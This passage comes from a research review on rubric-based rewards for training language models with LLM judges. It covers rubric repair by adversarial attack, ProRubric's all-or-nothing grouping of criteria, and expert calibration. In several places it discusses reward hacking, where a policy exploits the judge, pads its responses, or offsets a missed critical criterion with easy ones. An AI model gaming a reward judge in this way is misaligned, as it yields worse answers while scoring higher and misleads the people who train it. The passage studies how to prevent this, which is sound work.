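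The method can fix both omissions and loose wording in a rubric. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the repair adds the continent. In another, a criterion about the definition of convergence doesn't specify what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes until the repair adds those details.

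The choice of repair depends on a confirmed defect rather than an uncertain verdict. A successful attack is still a kind of disagreement, between a judge that follows the rubric and one that assesses quality directly. It can expose a lenient reading of the rubric that every rubric judge shares, which neither repeated verdicts nor a panel of similar judges would reveal. Its weakness is that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

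Across nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was 71.7% in a simpler version where the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% in another where it wrote a response that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. Neither version had the second judge confirm a defect, which may explain part of the difference. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, so most of the gain must come from better criteria rather than more of them.

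Yang and colleagues then trained three policies, each with several kinds of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often beat the next best by less than a point. The researchers did not track how often the policies exploited the judge, and they call their evidence on that point indirect.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

To stop a policy from making up for one missed critical criterion with several easy ones, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the steps of a professional protocol. In triage these are ruling out dangerous causes, working up the case and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns its weight only if all of its criteria hold:

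reward = Σ W·S / Σ W

W is the total weight of the criteria in a dimension, and S is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Each dimension also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the dimension's credit whatever else the response contains.

When criteria are grouped so that a dimension earns credit only if all of them are met, the gain from learning one criterion depends on how often the policy meets the others. Suppose a dimension has three criteria that the policy meets independently. If it meets each of the other two half the time, learning the third earns credit in only 25% of responses. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, learning the third earns credit in 81%. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for meeting easy criteria in isolation and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished dimension.

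Adding an unwarranted high-risk test to the untrained model's answers raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum and lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. In training, appropriateness on HealthBench's consensus criteria reached 26.0 with the weighted sum and 36.8 with ProRubric, while coverage rose from 32.1 to 35.0. ProRubric without its failure clauses reached 34.5 on appropriateness. With a larger policy of eight billion parameters, appropriateness was 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

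The smaller policy still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric adds up the dimensions as before, so extra material can still earn points, and the trained policy's responses were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Giving each response one overall rating with the unchanged rubric did just as well in medicine, at 36.7. ProRubric's advantage was clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of lost appropriateness, while the methods that kept the criteria's wording recovered at most 3.2.

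ProRubric regroups the whole rubric without looking for unstable verdicts, which could increase their effect on the score. Suppose a response clearly meets every criterion in a dimension of weight 10 except a disputed one of weight 2. The judge's reading of that criterion moves the score by two points under a weighted sum, but can move it by ten under ProRubric. A developer should therefore clarify disputed criteria before grouping them.

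### Asking experts before training

None of these methods can determine which of two reasonable readings the rubric's author intended. Mehta and colleagues have the author settle this one criterion at a time. The author writes a criterion, grades a reference response by hand and compares that grade with the judge's verdict. If they differ, the author decides whether the wording is ambiguous and, if so, revises it. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

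One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to "his heart". The criterion's author then specified that alliteration means repeating the initial consonants of stressed syllables, and the judge and author agreed on both versions of the poem. Here, disagreement identified the criterion to repair, and because the judge disagreed with the author, the new wording follows the intended reading. This method takes expert time for every criterion, and each prompt in this dataset has 10 to 40 criteria.

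A four-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on about 900 of these prompts met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%, and also improved on two outside tests. Mehta and colleagues trained it once and did not compare calibrated with uncalibrated criteria, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration.

Rubric writers can also test the finished rubric as a whole by comparing its ranking of responses with an expert's. In the stent group, an expert who wants the policy to ask about location would put the first response above the second and third, and all three above the fourth. Of these five ordered pairs, the rubric that accepts the regional remark gets three right, and the reworded one gets all five. If the expert ranks the responses without seeing the rubric, the comparison can also reveal omissions in the rubric and a misreading that all the judges share.

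*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer et al., 2026) includes such a check in a method developed at the investment company Vanguard. The policy rewrites a user's question into a better search query. Experts grade about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 on whether the retrieved documents answer the question, and explain each grade. The explanations become four weighted criteria, including whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent and the important names. Before training, Bansal and colleagues compare the judge's rubric scores with the experts' grades. The scores must separate strong rewrites from weak ones and rank them in the experts' preferred order.

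The check is easier to pass than it seems because the rewrites come from the same set that produced the criteria, although the experts' grades are hidden from the judge. The weak rewrites are also easy to spot, since they either copy the question or fail to retrieve an answer. A harder test would use new cases. It would also have experts rank several good responses to the same prompt, because scoring mistakes among the best responses matter most in training.

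Training on a combination of the rubric score and an automatic retrieval score improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% over a pass-or-fail reward. The combined reward also distinguished between responses in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. These results support the finer-grained reward but do not show how much the expert check contributed.

A ranking collected before training covers only the kinds of response that exist at that point, so the developer needs new expert rankings as the policy's responses change.
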